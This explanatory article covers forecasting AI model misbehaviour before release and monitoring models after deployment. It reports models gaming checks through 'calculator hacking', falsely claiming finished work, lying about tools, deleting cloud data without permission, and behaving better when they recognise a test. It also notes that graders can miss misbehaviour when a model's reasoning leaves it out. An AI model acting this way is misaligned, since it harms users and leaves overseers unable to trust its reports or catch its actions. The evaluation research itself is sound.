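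The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for the actual forecast of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since fixed.

Some of this error cancels when a developer compares two models in the same environment. Replay predicted a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, whose real rate was 63.4. Both predictions are much too low, but the predicted ratio between the models is off by a factor of only 1.2. The errors may not cancel for calculator hacking, which depends on how a model uses its browser, because an unrealistic browser may affect one candidate much more than another.

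The age of the conversations matters too. In a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though this comparison also reflects updates to the models' instructions. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### How a new model changes its own conversations

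Because the prefixes are fixed, the replay leaves out induced shift, the change in users' requests that the new model itself causes. A model that is better at long tasks will attract more of them, and people who find that it refuses less may ask for more. Within a replayed conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the user's latest message responds to the old model's behaviour.

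This can reverse the ranking of two candidates. Suppose long tasks make up 5% of today's requests. Candidate A misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 ordinary requests and 100 times per 100,000 long tasks, while candidate B's rates are 20 and 50.

| Candidate | Replay forecast per 100,000 | Share of long tasks after release | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.5 | 30% | 37.0 |
| B | 21.5 | 5% | 21.5 |

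Model A does better in the replay, but people give it more long tasks because it is good at them. A developer who expected this could give long tasks more weight in the forecast. The developer would have to estimate the share of long tasks from another source, such as earlier releases or a limited trial, because the replay gives every candidate the same requests.

The GPT-5.4 results put some limit on how large this problem could be, since the factor of 2.5 includes any change GPT-5.4 caused in its own conversations. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a model that can do something quite new.

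### Replaying work that involves tools

A test environment that differs from the real one is a larger problem for agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using online services. One task can involve hundreds of these actions, and each result depends on the state of other systems at the time, which the developer usually can't restore. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

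Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. The simulator could consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only connections to online services. If the candidate repeated a command from the original record, the simulator could return the original result. If the command needed only the code, the simulator could run it on the copy.

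To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its misbehaviour rates were also close to those in real use, which is more direct evidence for a forecast. The original record helps less when a candidate approaches a task differently, so the simulation is probably least realistic for the candidates that differ most from the current model.

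### Evaluation awareness

A forecast can also underestimate bad behaviour because the candidate behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". To measure it in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as real use or tests. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

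| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76.0% |

Traditional evaluations were easy to recognise by their format, such as exam-style questions. Real conversations that the classifier mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

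In the replayed conversations, the model shows slightly fewer signs of suspecting a test than in the real ones. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because remarks about being tested tend to appear when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, which happens less in a replay without simulated tools. If so, fewer such remarks can indicate an unrealistic environment.

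Evaluation awareness is more common in simulated agent work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, fewer than Sol's 73.

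If Astra never misbehaved in the 9.6% of tasks where it showed awareness of being tested, and those tasks were otherwise typical, its true rate would be about 1.11 times the measured one. That correction is too small to explain the difference between the models. But the tasks may not be typical, since a failed tool call can lead both to remarks about a test and to risky workarounds. OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks where neither showed awareness. Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags on those tasks, versus 53% fewer on all tasks. This check can't detect awareness that the model doesn't write down.

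The graders create a similar problem, because they judge misbehaviour partly from the model's written reasoning. The same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the graders missing more misbehaviour. This matters more for subtle deception than for highly destructive actions, which a monitor can usually identify from the actions alone.

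### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecasts a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, but calls the method experimental and acknowledges significant biases in some estimates.

By July, OpenAI had changed its replay software so much that GPT-5.5's measured rates could no longer be compared with the forecasts, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The card reports a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not significantly different from GPT-5.5's rate. So most of the gap between 56 and 8.6 probably comes from how OpenAI measures harassment. To score a forecast, a developer has to keep the old software and graders running, or repeat the old forecast with the new ones.

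The July card checks the environment by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour, where several errors were too large to be chance. The card then compares GPT-5.6 Sol's replays with GPT-5.5's replays, rather than with real use, so that errors common to both cancel. It forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons. With 20 categories and no real changes, up to two would appear significant on average.

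OpenAI roughly checked one forecast in the card. The replay of internal coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff's actual use of the model. The alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September, contains a new forecast for internal coding work but doesn't report how accurate GPT-5.6's ChatGPT forecasts were.

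### Replaying public conversations

People outside the company can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

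When choosing between models, their ranking matters more. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. This is clearly better than chance (p = 0.0025), but more than a third of choices made this way would be wrong.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. Within each category, they ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their rates in real use, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. The replay also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate, although the models in the original conversations predate that behaviour. The predicted rates are less reliable than the rankings, and a range that covers 95% of the outcomes has to allow for an error of a factor of about 11 in either direction.

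The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agent work, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error on deceptive behaviour in Williams and colleagues' test rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. In the larger comparison, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. It is hard to tell from a confident answer whether the model's reasoning was also confident.

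Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare the results with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Both may mostly measure ordinary faults such as overconfidence, so the agreement doesn't show that replaying WildChat prompts can predict rare, severe failures.

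### Failures too rare to replay

A replay can only reveal failures that occur in its sample. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often, then weighting the results to match how common those conversations really are, but the developer first has to know which conversations are risky.

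Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe and test a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. Instead of counting failures, the developer computes the probability p of a failure on each prompt, even where it is tiny, and converts it to a risk score such as

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts with a score above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest prompts, ln S(ψ) falls along a straight line as ψ rises. The developer fits the line to the highest scores in the evaluation and extends it to rarer prompts. Suppose that in an evaluation of about 1,000 prompts, one in 100 scores above −2.2 and one in 1,000 above −1.7. The threshold ψ then rises by 0.5 each time the fraction of prompts above it falls tenfold.

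| Rarity of the prompt | Risk score | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.7 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.2 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.7 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.2 | 29% |

The evaluation may contain no failures, yet it implies that the riskiest of a million prompts will cause one almost a third of the time. The developer needs a failure whose probability is easy to compute. The probability that a reply starts with a particular word is easy to compute, but the probability of fabricated facts is hard to compute because they can take too many forms to list.

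Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, counting an offensive first word as a failure. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This may be because the tail curves instead of following a straight line, or because the evaluation lacks a rare kind of prompt. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 contains a trick that defeats the model's safeguards, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100.

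These errors depend on the shape of each model's tail, so they may not cancel when a developer compares candidates. Two models with the same highest scores in an evaluation can have very different worst cases in use. No forecast based only on common prompts can distinguish them if scores on those prompts don't help predict scores on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. During training they repeatedly split the prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. To keep the model from becoming predictable by becoming riskier, they allow only adjustments that lower a prompt's risk. They tested this on a game in which a model must never reveal a password from its instructions. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than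 6 when they trained the model only to lower its risk. On the toxic prompts, they used a version that alters the model as little as possible, and the median reduction for one small model was a factor of 3.3.

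## Checking the forecast after release

To check a forecast, the developer has to record it before the release and not change it afterwards. The record should include the forecast for every candidate, the held-out scores, the predicted class shares, the code that will measure the outcome, and the measurement date. OpenAI froze its GPT-5.4 forecasts by registering them publicly. The measurement date has to allow for labels that arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

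### Scoring level, order and direction

Suppose a developer has released four models and kept the forecast for each.

| Release | Held-out accuracy (H) | Forecast (F) | Realised accuracy (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 84% |
| 2 | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| 4 | 92% | 93% | 91% |

**Level.** The developer compares the forecast's errors with those of someone who expects no degradation:

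level score = 1 − Σ|F − A| / Σ|H − A|.

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is only as good as the held-out score gets 0. Here the forecast's errors add up to 10 points and the held-out score's add up to 16, so the forecast scores 1 − 10/16 = 0.375. Scoring the predicted drop in accuracy gives the same result, because the predicted drop (H − F) and the realised drop (H − A) start from the same held-out score H, so they differ by A − F. The realised accuracy is also an estimate. If it comes from 400 labelled cases, its standard error in the third release is 1.8 points, so the five-point miss in that release is probably real, while the one-point miss in the second may be noise.

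The order score is the share of pairs that the forecasts rank correctly, meaning that (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)(Aᵢ − Aⱼ) > 0. The forecasts rank five of the six pairs correctly and reverse only releases 2 and 3.

The direction score is the share of releases in which F − H and A − H have the same sign. Here it is three out of four, because the developer expected the fourth model to improve but it got slightly worse. The score means little unless it is compared with the score from always predicting a fall, which would have been four out of four here because all four models lost accuracy.

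A signal can rank years correctly by error but underestimate how much the error grows. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) compared the yearly error of a classifier trained on Reddit data from 2019 with a label-free signal, the average of one minus the model's confidence. The signal put nine of the ten pairs of years in the right order, but it rose only from 24.1% to 26.8% by 2023, while the error rose from 15.3% to 34.5%.

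### The candidate that nobody deployed

The order score above compares models that were in use at different times. To judge a choice, the developer needs to know how the candidates available at the same time would have ranked in use, but only one of them was deployed. Suppose candidate A is forecast to reach 85% and candidate B 84%, and the developer deploys A, which reaches exactly 85%. The level score is perfect, but if B would have reached 88%, the developer chose the wrong model and can't tell from the record.

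When the shift comes from outside, shadow deployment solves this problem. The developer runs the rejected candidates on the same incoming cases as the deployed model, without acting on their outputs, and scores all the models once the labels arrive. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, large payment processors do this as standard practice.

Under induced shift, a shadow test can be badly wrong, because it scores the rejected candidate on data influenced by the deployed one. In the earlier two-class example with τ = −0.2, model B keeps an accuracy of 83.0% when deployed, while model A would fall to 75.5% if it were deployed instead. If the developer deploys B, the classes stay almost equally common, so A scores 83.3% in the shadow test and the developer would wrongly conclude that A had been the better choice.

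| Remedy | What the developer observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Every candidate's accuracy on the winner's data | Leaves out the shift each rejected candidate would cause |
| Split traffic | Two models in use at the same time | Both models alter the same population |
| Trial of the runner-up in a separate region | The runner-up's accuracy under its own shift | Regions differ, and some users get a model with a worse forecast |
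| Backtest on past releases | Forecast errors for many deployed models | No outcomes for the rejected candidates |

In a backtest, the developer takes each past release, fits the shift predictor only to records from before the release date, and forecasts the performance of the model that was then deployed. Comparing these forecasts with actual performance gives an estimate of the typical forecast error without affecting users. The estimate will be too low if the developer used the same releases to design the method. A regional trial is worth the expense mainly when the candidates' forecasts were close and choosing the wrong model would have serious consequences.

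### Why split traffic can mislead

Companies usually compare two models in an A/B test, which assigns users to one or the other at random. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe what goes wrong when the models also shape what users and suppliers do. If a share ρ of users gets the new model, the bias is

bias(ρ) = (difference measured in the test) − (difference between two full deployments).

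Suppose users click on 10% of recommendations under the current model and would click on 12% if the new one served everyone. Part of that gain depends on creators changing their content to suit the new model, which few will do during a test that serves it to 5% of users. If the click rate in the test is 10.5% for the new model and 10% for the current one, the measured gain is 0.5 percentage points, the true gain is 2, and the bias is −1.5.

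Zheng and Zhao of the gaming platform Roblox report that a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but analyses after each phase found a gain. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in their tests. They publish no figures, and other changes around the launches could have contributed. Tests can also overstate how well a new model will do after release. For example, spammers may not bother to adapt to a new filter while it protects only one user in twenty.

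Shared training data can even reverse the result of an A/B test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, study recommenders that keep learning from users' responses. A greedy recommender always shows the item that has done best so far. If 10% of users would click on item 1 and 8% on item 2, but the first few viewers of item 1 happen not to click, it may show item 2 forever. In an A/B test with pooled data, the other recommender keeps trying item 1, and the greedy one learns from those trials without having to run them itself. It then looks better, although it would do worse alone. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's true disadvantage grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the test shows a small advantage. The test still picks the better algorithm when the other one is worse because it experiments too much.

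Companies normally raise a new model's share of traffic in steps, which allows a suggested check on the test result. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner's share rises, the test result is probably wrong. Keeping the two models' data separate removes the cause of this error, but each model then learns from less data, and the company has to maintain two training systems. *BAFF* (2026) proposes a compromise for online advertising auctions: filtering out some of the other model's records where the two models would have made very different decisions.

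### Telling induced shift from outside shift

If accuracy falls after a release, the developer needs to know how much of the fall the model caused. In the mixture that Lee and Zrnic use, Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ, the outside part Pₜ is the same for every model. It therefore cancels when two models are in use at the same time:

Dₜ(A) − Dₜ(B) = (1 − αₜ)(D(A) − D(B)).

Suppose two similar regions used mail filter B last year, and phishing made up 25% of unwanted mail in both. This year one region switches to filter A, and phishing rises to 40% there and to 30% in the region that kept B. If senders had finished adapting to B, the five-point rise in the region that kept it is outside shift, and the other ten points in the region that switched come from replacing B with A.

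A developer with only one population can alternate predictions over time instead. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built the CheckerBoard detector on this idea:

1. Divide the range of a feature into blocks and give every case in a block the same prediction, 0 or 1, whatever the right answer is.
2. After a fixed number of cases, the trial length, swap the predictions.
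3. Within each trial, measure whether cases of each class became more or less common, separately for those that received a correct prediction and those that received a wrong one.
4. Test whether the two sets of changes differ.

If a kind of case becomes more common each time a swap changes its prediction to 1, and less common each time a swap changes it back to 0, the predictions are the likely cause. Shift from outside causes would continue regardless of the swaps.

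In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the detector usually found induced shift unless it was weak or the trials were short, and it still worked when the researchers added gradual outside shift. It failed when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. With no induced shift, it gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance level of 1%. It also missed every induced shift in a credit-card data set where only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. No one could use it in a hospital, because it gives wrong predictions on purpose. It works best early on, because once a deployed model has pushed the data to a stable state, there is no further change to detect.

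The mixture also gives a condition for retraining to keep up with both kinds of shift. Lee and Zrnic prove that each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)k, where k depends on how strongly the data respond to the model and on the shape of the loss. If k = 1.2 and all the shift is induced, retraining is not guaranteed to converge. If half the data come from outside (αₜ = 0.5), the factor is 0.6, so the distance shrinks. But outside drift also moves the stable model, and if it moves by 0.1 per round, the retrained model ends up at most 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 behind it.

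### Monitors that need few or no labels

While the developer waits for labels, a monitor can give an early indication of how much performance has dropped. Its alarm level should depend on the forecast. If the developer expected a drop of four points, a drop of that size confirms the forecast, and only a clearly larger one calls for action.

**D3M.** *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor based on disagreement between models. After release, it needs only a batch of unlabelled cases from use, not the training data. During training, the classifier learns a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single set, so the developer can draw many alternative versions of its predictions. D3M computes the fraction of cases on which each version disagrees with the classifier's normal answer, and keeps the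 largest fraction, φ. The developer first computes φ for many held-out batches, then raises an alarm if φ for a new batch is above, say, 90% of the held-out values. The reasoning is that if models that fit the old data equally well disagree on the new data, the old data don't determine which answer is right.

The researchers prove that, for an idealised two-class version of D3M, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples. With enough new cases, this version also detects harmful shifts if the largest possible disagreement is greater on the new data than on the old. Otherwise, the detection rate stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive. With batches of 50, D3M detected 69% of harmful shifts on heart-disease records, 74% on CIFAR-10.1 and 99% on Camelyon17. The best earlier disagreement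 method, which needs the training data, detected 82%, 83% and 96%. The heart-disease result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. On hospital records from later years, where the model's performance had hardly changed, D3M rarely raised an alarm.

**The suitability filter.** D3M raises an alarm only if it finds evidence of harm, whereas *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) approves a classifier only if it finds evidence that accuracy has not fallen too far. It uses two labelled samples from the old setting and one unlabelled sample from the new one. The developer fits a logistic regression on the first labelled sample to predict, from the classifier's confidence and similar signals, how likely each answer is to be correct. The filter averages these estimates separately over the second labelled sample and the new sample. It labels the classifier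 suitable only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new average is more than a margin m below the old one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the averages are 85% and 83%, the margin is five points, and the standard error of the difference is one point. The new average of 83% is three standard errors above the limit of 80%, so the classifier passes. It would not pass if the standard error were 2.5 points.

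If the estimated chances are calibrated in both settings, the probability of wrongly passing a classifier is at most the chosen significance level. A few labels from the new setting can correct for poor calibration:

m′ = m + (overestimate on old data) − (overestimate on new data).

If the estimates are one point too high on the old data and four points too high on the new, the margin shrinks from five points to two, and the classifier in the example no longer passes. Pouget and colleagues tested the filter without this correction on satellite photographs, with a margin of zero. In nearly 29,000 experiments, it never passed a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. Those experiments reuse 46 batches of new data and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

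Both monitors assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) points out that a change in how labels arise can reduce accuracy even when the inputs look the same. This kind of change happens when predictions change outcomes, and neither monitor can detect it from inputs and confidence alone.

**Prediction-powered risk monitoring.** Detecting changed outcomes takes at least some true labels. The method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combines a few of these with many synthetic labels from a second model. In its simplest form, the estimated loss is

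(synthetic loss on unlabelled cases) + (true loss − synthetic loss on labelled cases).

If the error on the labelled cases is 15% by the true labels but 11% by the synthetic ones, the synthetic labels understate the error there by 4 percentage points. The estimate for the unlabelled cases adds this difference to the error implied by their synthetic labels. If that error is 12%, the estimate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average loss since release exceeds an upper bound on the loss before release by more than a tolerance.

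The chance of ever raising a false alarm is below a limit the developer sets, however bad the synthetic labels are and whatever kind of shift occurs. This requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current ones, which a lender can't provide if it has labels only for accepted applicants.

The researchers used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

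| Task | Loss crosses the limit | Alarm, true and synthetic labels | Alarm, true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language model answering questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

A monitor without labels raised no alarm in the image test. The synthetic labels shorten the delay by only 30 to 40 steps, and the remaining delay is several times that long. The monitor also tracks the average loss since release, so a long period of good performance can hide a new problem. If the loss rises by ten points after 100 good steps and the tolerance is five points, the average takes another 100 steps to reach the limit.

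### Relaxing a threshold step by step

If one model has a decision threshold that the developer can adjust, a series of small, checked changes can replace one large forecast. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, use the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants with a low predicted risk. A higher threshold λ means fewer automatic approvals and fewer losses. The lender starts at a value so cautious that it causes no loss, collects data, and then moves to the lowest λ for which

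(loss of λ on current data) + (margin for sampling error) + τ(λ_current − λ) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable loss. The last term on the left allows for the shift that the change itself may cause, much as the performative confidence bounds do for whole models.

Suppose α = 0.30, τ = 1, the current threshold is 0.8 and the sampling margin is 0.03. A threshold of 0.7 with a loss of 0.12 on current data is acceptable because 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.25, which is below α. A threshold of 0.6 with a loss of 0.17 gives 0.17 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.40, which is too high. The lender deploys the new threshold, collects fresh data and repeats the calculation, stopping when the next step would be very small.

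With a probability the lender chooses, every threshold used keeps the expected loss below α, and the last one brings it within a set distance of α. This guarantee requires τ to be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses to the threshold, which the lender has to judge from knowledge of the domain. In a test on credit records, the researchers simulated applicants who lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for approval. The method kept the loss below 0.3 when τ was as large as the theory requires, and also for some smaller values. A larger τ is safer but takes more rounds, and each round may last years if the lender has to wait for defaults.

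### Finding out why a forecast failed

When the realised accuracy differs from the forecast, the developer can first split the error into two parts. Let Tᵢ and Λᵢ be the forecast and actual shares of class i, and Sᵢ and S′ᵢ the model's accuracy on that class before and after release. Then

F − A = Σ(Tᵢ − Λᵢ)Sᵢ + Σ Λᵢ(Sᵢ − S′ᵢ).

Suppose the developer forecast an overall accuracy of 82%, based on class shares of 60% and 40% and class accuracies of 90% and 70%. After release, the shares are 50% each, accuracy on the second class has fallen to 64%, and overall accuracy is 77%. Two of the five missing points come from the wrong shares and three from the fall in class accuracy. Because class accuracy fell, the change was not a pure label shift, and a better forecast of the shares alone would not have removed the whole error.

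| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | The old held-out examples get a different score when the developer runs them through the live system |
| Outside shift | The data change in the same way where the old model is still in use |
| Wrong shift statistic | Past models with nearly equal statistics led to different data |
| Too little variety in past deployments | The new model's statistic lies far outside the range of the earlier ones |
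| Changed mechanism | From some date on, the same statistic leads to different data than before |

Measurement error is the cause that takes the least effort to check, and missing it wastes the most work. Leest and colleagues note that a change in the population may require retraining, while a fault in the data pipeline requires a repair. Retraining on faulty records would build the fault into the next model.

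A wrong statistic and a changed mechanism can look alike. Suppose four past mail filters each caught 90% of phishing, and phishing later made up 20% of unwanted mail after two of them and 35% after the other two. If the two filters followed by 35% both missed phishing messages sent as pictures, the statistic should include the catch rate for such messages. If they were instead the two most recent filters, senders have probably changed their methods, and the older records should count for less. Too little variety among past filters is easier to recognise. If they all caught between 85% and 95% of phishing and the new one catches 60%, the shift predictor had to extrapolate. Refitting with the new record added should then give a curve that also fits the old records.

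Forecasts that rely on an outcome model learned from logs can also be affected by a change in a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the prediction and the outcome. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* distinguishes this from a change in the causal effect. A change in the confounder alters the associations in the logs but not the effect. A small randomised test can tell the two apart, because its estimate changes only if the effect has changed.

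Several of these causes could often explain the same failed release. The developer can narrow them down if it is able to put an older model back into service in one region. If the data there return to what they were when that model was last in use, the mechanism hasn't changed, and the problem is in the statistic or in the range of past deployments. If they don't, something other than the new model has changed.
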